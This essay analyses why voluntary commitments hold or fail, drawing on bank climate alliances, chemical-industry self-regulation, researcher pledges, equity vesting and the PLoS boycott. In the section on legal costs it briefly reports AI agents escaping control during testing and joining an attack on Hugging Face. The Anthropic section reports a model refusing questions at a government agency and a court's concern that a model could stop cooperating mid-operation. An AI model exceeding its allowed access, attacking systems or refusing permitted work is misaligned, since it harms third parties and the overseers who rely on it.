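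The departures thus also affected the banks that stayed, which first got looser rules and then had no alliance to belong to. Each exit probably also made staying less attractive, since hostile politicians can single out a smaller group more easily and its members face more competitors without such commitments. A similar thing happened to the alliance for asset managers, which suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, withdrew.

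Closing the alliance did not cancel the banks' own targets. UNEP FI, the UN body that was the alliance's secretariat, still publishes the guidance and says it helped almost 150 banks set more than 500 sector-specific targets. Most of these targets run to 2030. Each bank now decides alone whether to keep reporting on them, and no secretariat can expel a bank that stops.

### Whether members lent differently

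While the alliance was still growing, Sastry and colleagues tested whether joining it changed what banks did. They tracked lending from 2018 to 2023 using the European Central Bank's register of loans to companies in the euro area, which covers nearly every loan relationship worth more than €25,000. Of the 331 banking groups in the register, 34 had joined.

A member's lending to steelmakers could fall because steelmakers wanted fewer loans from every bank, rather than because of the pledge. To separate the two, the researchers combined three comparisons: before and after a bank joined, between sectors it had targeted and other sectors, and between members and non-members. Suppose a member cuts its steel lending by 10% and its other lending by 4%, while a non-member cuts steel by 9% and the rest by 3%. Steel lending fell by 6 percentage points more than other lending at both banks, so the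 estimated effect of joining is zero. Their preferred version also compared loans from different banks to the same company in the same year, which removes the effect of changes in that company's demand for credit.

A study of banks that made climate pledges found no effect on their lending to the sectors they had targeted. It ruled out, with 95% confidence, a cut of more than 2.7%. Worldwide figures for mining, a category that includes coal, oil and gas, ruled out a cut of more than 4%. Banks with pledges were about 3 percentage points more likely than other banks to take on a new borrower in a sector they had targeted, and they did not significantly increase their financing of renewable power compared with other banks.

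Banks often say they would rather help polluting customers change than abandon them, so the researchers also tested whether customers changed. Companies whose main lender had joined were no more likely to set climate targets, and their emissions did not fall significantly, according to the verified figures required by the European carbon market.

An earlier version of the study by Sastry and colleagues reported that banks with climate commitments reduced credit to the sectors they had targeted, but no more than banks without such commitments. A member bank could have truthfully reported that its credit to those sectors was falling and presented this as proof that it was keeping its word.

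Mining made up 1.39% of worldwide lending at the banks that joined, compared with 0.47% at other banks. This reverses the usual pattern, in which those with the least to change are the ones that join. Joining raised a bank's environmental performance score by an average of 0.77 on a ten-point scale, much as companies' scores rose when they announced the targets that Jiang and colleagues studied.

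The study's main weakness is its timing. Most members joined in 2021 and the data end in 2023, but the targets are for 2030, so banks may have planned to make their cuts later. If the alliance also influenced banks outside it, the comparison would not detect it. The study covers only European banks, so it doesn't show what JPMorgan or Goldman Sachs did. Still, the European results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the alliance was organising a boycott of fossil fuels.

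Other studies have found more evidence of an effect. Kacperczyk and Peydró, cited in Kaspereit's review, found that high-emitting companies received less credit after their banks committed to science-based targets. Their study covers an earlier period and sorts borrowers by emissions rather than by the sectors the banks had chosen. Sastry and colleagues warn that results in this field are very sensitive to such choices. *Walking the Talk?* (2025) surveyed 644 chief executives and heads of credit at banks in 33 low- and middle-income countries and found greener lending practices at banks that had signed international climate initiatives. Companies that borrowed from those banks were also more likely to make green investments. Screening may explain both findings, so they are better evidence that signing indicates how a bank behaves than that it changes the bank's behavior. The European study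 compares the same banks before and after joining, so it is the better guide to a pledge's effect, at least over two years.

### Why researchers are a different case

A company can measure its emissions against a base year and report a yearly total, and its shareholders can question its board. Regulators also hold figures on carbon-market emissions and bank loans that signatories can't easily distort. No researcher publishes an annual figure for weapons work, so nobody could compile a table of 5,218 signatories like the one for the 1,041 companies. If failures went almost unnoticed even among companies that file annual reports, organisers of a researchers' pledge shouldn't count on publicity to deter breaches unless they pay someone to look for them.

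A company can try hard and still miss a climate target because a supplier fails or its sales grow, whereas a researcher who has promised not to work on a weapon can nearly always keep the promise by refusing. The executives who announced a company's target are also replaced by successors who may never have believed in it, while a researcher who is tempted to break a pledge is the person who made it. Some people keep a promise simply because they made it, and studies of share prices and loan books can't measure how many.

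## What it costs to break a pledge, and to keep it

People who keep a promise simply because they made it would feel bad about breaking it. Any other loss a signatory suffers for breaking a pledge comes from other people, who can impose it only if they find out.

### A condition for a pledge to hold

Let p be the chance that someone sees a breach and attributes it to the signatory, L the loss the signatory then suffers, s the signatory's own discomfort, and g the gain from breaking the pledge. The pledge holds while

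p × L + s > g

Suppose p is 0.4, L is 5 and s is 1, in whatever units the signatory uses to weigh money against reputation and conscience. The expected loss from breaking the pledge is then 0.4 × 5 + 1 = 3, so the signatory turns down an offer worth 2 and accepts one worth 4. The signatory would turn down the larger offer too if p rose above 0.6, L above 7.5, or s above 2.

The expected loss from breaking a pledge is the probability of being caught, p, multiplied by the loss if caught, L, so raising one achieves nothing while the other is zero. Anyone with the emissions figures could see which companies had missed their 2020 climate targets, but those companies lost almost nothing by missing them. For an anonymous signatory, p is close to zero, however angry colleagues would be if they found out.

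Real signatories can only guess at p and L, and some never make the calculation because they consider a promise binding. For these signatories, s is larger than any gain they are likely to be offered. The condition still helps explain why a pledge that held at first might fail later.

All four terms can change over time. The chance of being caught falls as organisers stop updating the list and colleagues who remember it retire, though it can rise sharply if somebody starts a tracker. The loss depends on how much people still care, and the tenth breach attracts less anger than the first. It may also grow as a signatory's career advances, since a laboratory director has more of a reputation to lose than a graduate student. Discomfort fades as signatories lose conviction, and it can disappear suddenly if they reinterpret the pledge. Organisers have least control over the gain. Few people who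 signed in 2018 can have foreseen how much money AI companies would later offer researchers.

Gradual change is enough to end a pledge. Suppose the same signatory has a standing offer worth 2. If p falls by 10% a year and nothing else changes, the pledge fails after seven years. If the offer also grows by 5% a year, the pledge fails after four. In both cases s stays at 1, so the signatory may be as sincere as ever.

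### Costs paid in advance and costs paid on breach

The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to make a threat or promise believable. They can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by committing so publicly that voters will punish them for backing down. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s.

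The condition above leaves out money already spent, because a signatory who paid 5 to prove their sincerity has lost it whether or not they later break the pledge. Spending in advance therefore helps outsiders tell committed people from casual ones (screening), while a loss incurred only on breach can change what a signatory does. Martin (2010) makes much the same distinction between signals and commitments in *International Institutions*.

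In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, which means exposing themselves to a penalty if they back down, although this also makes war more likely. Part of the attraction is that people who keep their word avoid the penalty. Leaders in the model also never bluff, but they know the stakes and soon have to decide whether to follow through. A researcher who signs a pledge at 25 has little idea how much they would gain by breaking it at 40, so they can sign sincerely and still break it.

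*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied these ideas to AI and added two kinds of cost to Fearon's. Instalment costs recur, as when a company agrees to continuing verification. Reducible costs are those a company bears at the start but may recover later, such as the expense of making a model easier to interpret if customers turn out to value that. One of the report's examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something similar. Anthropic gave up the advantage of being first, so the delay was better evidence of caution than a statement would have been.

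On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced another delay, postponing pretraining, the first and longest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that the company estimated its lead over the main Chinese developers at six to twelve months, so six weeks is a real sacrifice. But its shares, which had only recently begun trading, rose 8%. If investors were rewarding the delay, the company gave up less than it appeared to, and outsiders can infer less from it. The delay also adds no penalty for hurrying in January.

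Researchers usually give up almost nothing by signing a pledge. It binds them through what they would lose by breaking it, which is also little if nobody checks. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it implies, and a signature is about as fakeable as a signal can be. Signing was riskier for the physicists who refused "Star Wars" money, because a senior Pentagon official was reluctant to fund outspoken critics and they might have lost other grants.

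Organisers could add a cost of either kind. They might ask each signatory to publish a page explaining which jobs the pledge would rule out, which would put off people who hadn't thought about it. Or they might take a deposit that goes to charity if the signatory is caught breaking the pledge. In the example, a deposit worth 2 raises L from 5 to 7 and the expected cost of breach from 3 to 3.8. The signatory would still accept the offer worth 4, because a deposit does little when six in ten breaches go unnoticed.

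### Responsible Care

After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association set up a programme called Responsible Care. Member companies promised to follow principles and codes on pollution, safety and dealings with their neighbours. In its early years, the programme had no outside auditors and no explicit sanctions for companies that fell short.

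Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used the federal inventory of toxic releases, which records emissions plant by plant, for 1987 to 1996. Because bigger plants naturally emit more, they compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with what they would expect from a plant of its size and industry. By this measure, members improved more slowly than companies outside the programme.

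Screening can't easily explain this result. Unusually, companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and a company with more to clean up should find the first improvements easier. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism had overcome peer pressure. A company could benefit from the programme's good name while leaving the expensive work to others, and it risked little by doing so, which means that L in the condition was close to zero.

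In a later study with a similar result, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Neither study shows that the promises themselves caused the harm. Members may have used the programme to hold off stricter regulation, or made less effort because they could point to their membership in public.

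In the 2000s the association began to require outside certification. Certification makes a company that ignores the codes more likely to be exposed, and a company that fails can lose the badge. But the auditors certify a company's procedures and records, so a plant with excellent paperwork could pass without emitting less. The effect of certification on emissions is less clear than what happened without it.

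### When the law attaches a cost

No law requires a company to promise that it will test its models safely, but if it makes that promise and misleads people, laws against deceptive business practices may apply. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

Such laws apply more easily to claims about the present than to promises about the future. A company's claim that it monitors every test is either true or false, but a company that promises never to build a certain weapon and changes its mind three years later may have meant the promise when it made it. A sincere promise is not usually a deception. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the company kept advertising the promise after abandoning it.

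On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents took part. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that it broke its own internal policies. A spokesperson replied that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

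The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, as well as restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and orders to change OpenAI's practices. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would come to $400,000 (80 × 2 × 2,500), a very small sum for OpenAI. Other ways of counting violations could produce a much larger total, and complying with the orders might cost more than any fine.

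The investigation has already made breaches easier to find. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Nonprofit trackers can ask a company for such a number but can't subpoena it. Even a subpoena has limits, since California accuses OpenAI of answering one with blog posts and redacted messages.

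California's SB 53 requires AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it if they develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

A company therefore can't avoid liability under SB 53 by publishing nothing, but it still chooses much of what its framework promises. It can also change the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Because the law makes breaking a promise more expensive but leaves it easy to withdraw one, an executive who expects trouble keeping a promise has good reason to rewrite it first, or to make it vague from the start.

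Lobbying had already narrowed SB 53, California's AI safety law. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how the bill lost safety and liability provisions before the governor signed it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the version that passed did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. A month after the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

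The front page of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law and doesn't mention SB 53. No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public by the end of November 2026, so companies have little basis for estimating what breaking their frameworks would cost. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

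None of this applies to an individual's pledge. A researcher who promises not to work on autonomous weapons isn't selling anything to the public, and SB 53 regulates developers, not their staff. Florida's own suit against OpenAI, described in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. But it concerns how he and the company marketed ChatGPT, not a personal promise about his own work. Unlike doctors, AI researchers have no licence to lose. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, which might help a signatory who speaks up, but it doesn't protect one who refuses an assignment.

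### What keeping its limits cost Anthropic

A signatory can also lose by keeping a pledge. This loss is part of g in the condition, because avoiding it is one of the gains from breaking the pledge.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's contractual limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic publicly refused to drop the limits. On 3 March the secretary of defence, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a risk to the military supply chain under two statutes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the designation let the government bar its contractors and subcontractors from using Anthropic's products.

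A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying, but the Pentagon's measures went much further, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. They included telling federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and telling military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it. Anthropic's refusal therefore put at risk its sales to companies with no part in the dispute.

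Anthropic's refusal is surprising given the numbers in the earlier example. Suppose the military contract was worth 2 to the company and the wider exclusion would cost it another 2. Giving in would then have gained it 4, which is more than the expected cost of breach of 3, so a signatory in that example would have given in. But the quarrel was public, so Anthropic could not have given in unnoticed. With p at 1 instead of 0.4, the cost of breach is 5 + 1 = 6, and the promise holds. Publicity may have tied the company's hands, as Fearon described. The refusal is good evidence that the limits meant something to Anthropic, but we can't tell from it how much was conviction and how much was fear of the reaction from staff and customers.

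Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk under the statute | An adversary | Any person |
| What prompted the designation, according to the court | The company's public criticism | The company's refusal of a contract term |
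| Outcome | Designation permanently blocked | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the company's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

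The appeals court in Washington applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which defines risk more broadly. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a model might stop cooperating in the middle of an operation and that people might die as a result. It did not require hostile intent on Anthropic's part, although the dissenting judge did.

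According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term prompted the order, which had nothing to do with the company's public advocacy on AI safety. On that view, Anthropic would have faced the same penalty if it had kept its limits quietly. The constitutional protection for speech that helped Anthropic in California would therefore do little for a company penalized only for keeping a similar promise.

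By 11 September, without waiting for the appeals court, the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Google had by then accepted a contract with a much weaker clause. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a Pentagon official had said the department's agreements with OpenAI and others supported all lawful uses. Without the full contracts, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI obtained the limits that Anthropic was punished for defending or weaker ones in similar words.

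Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, one designation is blocked but the other remains in force, so the Pentagon can still order contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work.

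## Pay, job offers and the alternatives open to a signatory

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it could keep selling to other customers, but a researcher usually has one employer and can lose their whole income by refusing work their commitment forbids. How much that hurts depends on their outside option, meaning the best alternative job, funding or outlet open to them.

The gain from breaking a pledge is roughly what the forbidden work offers minus what the best permitted work offers. Suppose again that a signatory expects to lose 3 by breaking her pledge, so she keeps it unless she would gain more than that. If she earns 10 in a permitted job, she turns down 12 from a weapons company (a gain of 2) but accepts 14 (a gain of 4). If a hospital would pay her 12, she turns down the 14 too. But if she loses her job and the best permitted one she can find pays 8, she accepts the weapons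 company's original offer of 12.

The pledge's wording determines which alternatives it permits. On Alex Turner's reading of the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, a signatory would have gained little by leaving Google for OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon, because those companies had accepted similar Pentagon terms. As more employers sign such contracts, fewer well-paid jobs remain for people who want to keep the pledge.

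### What AI researchers are offered

AI companies seldom publish what they pay an individual, so the best-known sums come from rivals and unnamed sources, and they don't show what an ordinary engineer earns. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers that large and that they weren't simple signing bonuses. The New York Times reported that summer that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years after he turned down half as much.

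Reliable figures for 2026 are even scarcer. Turner has mentioned a $15 million retention bonus, but as an example of what Google might pay, not as an offer he knew of. The terms of employment are sometimes better documented than the amounts. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said its employees had to stay six months before they owned any of their shares.

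### How shares tie people to an employer

Much of a researcher's pay can take the form of shares. The figures below are invented, but the steps are typical.

1. The company promises a new researcher 48,000 shares worth $100 each, or $4.8 million in all.
2. The shares vest, meaning that they become the researcher's property, in instalments over four years. That is 1,000 shares a month.
3. Nothing vests until the researcher has stayed six months. Someone who leaves after four months gets nothing, and someone who leaves after six keeps 6,000 shares, worth $600,000.
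4. Anyone who leaves forfeits the shares that haven't vested. After two years, that is half the grant.
5. Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. The owner usually has to wait until the company arranges a sale to investors or joins a stock exchange.

If the share price triples in the first two years, the unvested half is worth $7.2 million instead of $2.4 million, so resigning costs the researcher three times as much even though no one has made them a new offer. Companies can also grant more shares every year, so that a valued employee always has unvested shares to lose by leaving.

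Money from selling shares makes it easier to refuse work. Current and former OpenAI employees reportedly sold $6.6 billion of shares in a single sale in October 2025. Someone with several million dollars can live without a salary for years, which few graduate students can do. High pay may therefore weaken a pledge while the shares are vesting and strengthen it afterwards, if the signatory still believes in it.

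### OpenAI's exit agreements

People who resign ordinarily lose only the shares that haven't yet vested. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares too. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and that the clause should not have been in its documents. Within days the company told former employees that it was releasing them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban also bound the company. OpenAI did this only after publicity, and people who had signed earlier had kept quiet until then.

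Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly, refused to sign. He said the shares he put at risk made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the threat, so he seems not to have lost them.

The 13 AI staff who signed that June's open letter objected to confidentiality agreements. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns and protection from retaliation, Verma and Tiku reported in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were too weak because they focus on illegal activity, while the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

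### Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic

Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. She points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, presumably long enough for their shares to vest.

The value of what Coxon gave up is not public. He could have collected a first instalment by waiting two months, but the rest required staying much longer, so he lost only that instalment by leaving when he did. He also kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. They may have made it easier for him to go without a salary, and they give him a financial interest in one of the two companies he criticised. Criticising OpenAI works against that interest, while criticising Anthropic might serve it.

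His resignation was a cost paid in advance, in Fearon's sense, so it is good evidence that he was sincere. But he had made no pledge, so his resignation isn't evidence that pledges bind anyone. The same is true of Kokotajlo, and of Turner, who left Google without another job and turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

Others who share Coxon's fears have stayed in their jobs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Alignment science is research on making AI systems do what people intend, so Hubinger could believe that his job reduces the danger.

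### Higher pay for work that people think is wrong

If many people refuse a kind of work, employers may have to pay more to get it done. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, looked for this premium in Swiss wages and in two laboratory experiments. They asked people to rate how immoral various industries were and compared the ratings with wage records from 2010 to 2016. An industry rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7% to 15% more per hour, depending on which industries they included and who rated them. They accounted for differences between workers, such as age and experience, but industries like weapons and tobacco may also pay more for reasons unrelated to disapproval.

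The experiments avoided this problem by changing only the moral character of the job. In the first, 240 participants in Zurich played a dice game in which they could earn more by lying, at the risk of harming another player and reducing a donation to UNICEF. The researchers classed the 27.5% who lied for gain as less concerned with morality. Groups of six then competed over 15 rounds for short jobs advising a stranger. In some groups the job was to give honest advice, while in others it was to recommend the one option out of ten that earned the stranger nothing and reduced a donation for malaria treatment. After every round, participants saw photographs of the others and learned who had been hired.

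Nearly everyone wanted the honest jobs. The less concerned participants asked for the dishonest ones 91% of the time, and the others 62%. Dishonest work paid about 2.6 Swiss francs more on average, a large premium when wages for honest work were settling at about 2.9 francs. Because of the refusals, dishonest groups stayed below four filled jobs a round, while honest groups came to fill six.

In the second experiment, with 354 participants, refusing could not reduce the amount of work, because a computer would do any of the four jobs in each round that people refused. The job was to send Americans a false statement about gun deaths among children and to move donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Human workers could give up 0.2 francs of pay to move less money, but the computer never moved less. A participant who cared only about the outcome should therefore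 have taken the job and moved less money.

Many of the participants more concerned with morality refused anyway. The more concerned group applied 79% of the time, compared with 97% for the less concerned group. The less concerned were also 21.5 percentage points more likely to be hired. One person asked to leave the session and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that the donations would be the same. In the last five rounds, the job paid about 60% more than a similar one that moved money in the opposite direction.

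These results suggest that the people who replace a refuser will, on average, care less about the harm. When hired, the less concerned participants paid to act more ethically 16% of the time, and the others did so 40% of the time. A job moved the balance between the two charities by 1.2 francs, or by 0.8 francs if the worker paid to limit it. At those rates, the average harm is about 1.14 francs with a less concerned worker and 1.04 with a more concerned one, a difference of about 9%. This estimate is rough because the rates also include people hired for the opposite job.

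Schneider and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people hired for the harmful job paid to do the more ethical thing 17 percentage points more often than people hired for the beneficial one. Higher wages explain part of the difference, and the workers may also have wanted to make up for taking the job. Evidently, at least some people who accept work that others refuse still care about its effects.

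The experiments paid a few francs for a few minutes' work, which is very different from a career in AI. High salaries in AI also don't show that employers pay extra to overcome moral objections to the work, since scarce skills would raise salaries anyway. But the experiments do suggest a problem for any large pledge. If enough signatories refuse the work, employers may raise their offers, which would give each remaining signatory more to gain from breaking the pledge.

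### "If I refuse, someone else will do it"

A signatory with a tempting offer may reason that refusing would achieve nothing. Written out in full, this replaceability argument needs five premises:

1. If I refuse, the employer will find someone else.
2. That person will do the work as well and as soon as I would.
3. That person will take at least as much care to limit the harm.
4. My refusal won't influence anyone else.
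5. Only the outcome matters, and not who brings it about.

It would follow that I may as well take the job.

Employers can often find equally good replacements for junior staff, just as the "Star Wars" office had plenty of other applicants. Turner, planning how to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon, judged that the company wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. If an employer has a 95% chance of replacing a junior engineer with someone who does 98% as much, refusing removes only about 7% of that engineer's contribution (1 − 0.95 × 0.98), which was small to begin with.

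Senior researchers are harder to replace. Only a few engineers have extensive experience building large, general AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026). If an employer has a 50% chance of finding a replacement who does 60% as much, refusing removes, on average, 70% of a much larger contribution. But the employer may lose less than this suggests. Google announced a successor to Demis Hassabis as head of DeepMind on the day he stepped aside. When Jeff Dean left, Google invested in his new company and agreed to supply it with computing power, so Google may still profit from his work.

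Scarcity also gives senior researchers the best outside options. Dean could start a company, and two other well-known Google researchers, John Jumper and Noam Shazeer, went to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. So the people whose refusal matters most give up the least by refusing, at least as a share of what they already have. A junior engineer who refuses may lose far more and have much less influence.

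The Zurich experiments cast doubt on the premise about care. If the replacement would be less careful, refusing changes the outcome for the worse, and a conscientious person has a reason to take the job. Coxon described this reasoning among his former colleagues in his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, and conclude that they must build the technology themselves. He objected that this conclusion requires extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. Anyone whose shares are still vesting also has a financial reason to believe it, though that doesn't make it false.

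Refusals can also influence other people. They may raise what employers have to pay for the work, as in the experiments, and a public resignation may make colleagues reconsider. In a post that had more than 115 million views within days, Coxon asked researchers whether they should shrug and say "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions. It is not known whether the post changed anyone's plans. A quiet refusal by an unknown engineer will rarely have such effects.

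Many people also reject the idea that only the outcome matters. The participants who turned down the gun job knew that someone or something else would do it, and still didn't want to do it themselves. A pledge to take no part in a kind of work fits that attitude because it concerns the signatory's own conduct, not the total amount of work done. The possibility of being replaced was also just as obvious on the day of signing, so anyone convinced by that argument had a good reason not to sign. After signing, the argument can at most justify withdrawing from the pledge, like the argument for staying at Google to have influence.

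### Bonuses and the weaker position of Google's staff

Several senior people who resign together are harder to replace than one. Turner considered organising such a group at Google and decided against it. He reasoned that the chief executive could break up the group by offering its most senior members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. If a few accepted, the others would no longer know who was still committed, and those who doubted that they could change anything alone would stay. If the plan needs all five members of a group to resign, and each has an 80% chance of doing so, it succeeds about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If bonuses lower each person's chance to 60%, it succeeds about 8% of the time.

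Google employees achieved more by protesting in 2018 than in 2026. In 2018, hundreds signed a letter against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Thousands eventually signed a petition, several employees resigned, and Google chose not to renew the contract. The 2026 letter against classified work eventually had around a thousand signatures, according to one researcher, but it did not stop the new Pentagon deal. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

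In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), current and former employees said their leverage had shrunk. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, blamed layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry. She said organising had also become harder because Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the 2026 deal because management had never clearly announced it.

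This testimony comes from people on one side of the dispute, and other things had also changed. In 2018 Google could drop a contract without much fear of punishment, but by 2026 the Pentagon had just tried to cut Anthropic off from military suppliers. Rivals had also accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that refusing would only put it at a disadvantage. Staff still had some influence. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some officials hesitated to rely on Google partly because its researchers had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. At OpenAI, employee protests and a customer boycott led Altman to apologise for a "sloppy and opportunistic" Pentagon deal and promise to renegotiate parts of it.

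### Scientists with nowhere else to publish

A pledge can also fail because there isn't enough permitted work for everyone who signed. In late 2000 a group of scientists calling itself the Public Library of Science (PLoS) began circulating an open letter about access to research. Signatories promised that from 1 September 2001 they would publish in, edit or review for, and personally subscribe to only journals that made their articles free online within six months of publication.

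Accounts of the letter often give a total of 34,000 signatures, but the number was lower when the boycott was due to begin. *Publish Free or Perish* (Scientific American, 2001) gives 15,817 by 21 April, and *PLoS plans to publish its own journals* (Hagan, 2001) gives 27,095 by 5 September. Doyle (2004), who worked for PLoS, put the total at more than 30,000 by the end of that month, though Russo, in *New adventures in science publishing*, gave "more than 28,000" after the deadline had passed. If the total did reach 34,000, thousands must have signed after the boycott was due to begin.

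Most publishers did not agree to the terms. Knight (2001) reported that, as the deadline arrived, the organisers admitted that too few journals had complied for the boycott to take full effect. They suggested that supporters with no better choice publish in the journals that came closest to complying. Signatories had promised to publish "only" in journals that met the terms, so the organisers were reinterpreting a promise they had written themselves.

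The 2001 letter ruled out most of the journals in which a biologist could make a career, whereas signatories of the later boycott of Elsevier could still send their papers to hundreds of other publishers' journals. Michael Ashburner, a Cambridge professor and one of the founders, told Davis (2001), in *27,000 scientists support challenge to restrictive journals*, that he would decline any invitation to publish with Elsevier. A postdoctoral researcher who needed a well-known journal on her CV to get a permanent job could hardly make the same commitment.

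Nobody seems to have counted how many signatories kept the promise. Downes, summarising a press article on his blog, wrote that the boycott appeared to have changed little behaviour. He added that the organisers had been planning their own journals all along, so these were not simply a response to the boycott's failure. The Public Library of Science wrote to signatories asking them to support the new journals, which would not restrict access. The first, *PLoS Biology*, appeared in October 2003, more than two years after signatories had promised to stop using the old ones.

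## Pledges that depend on others joining

A conditional pledge takes effect only if others also commit, so nobody has to act alone. By contrast, the biologists who signed the Public Library of Science's letter promised to stop using most journals on a fixed date, regardless of how many colleagues were ready to do the same.

### What a pledge can depend on

The simplest condition is a minimum number of signatories. A neuroscientist might promise to publish her computer code once 100 colleagues have promised the same. Anyone can check whether that number has been reached, and no single person can block the pledge by refusing to sign.

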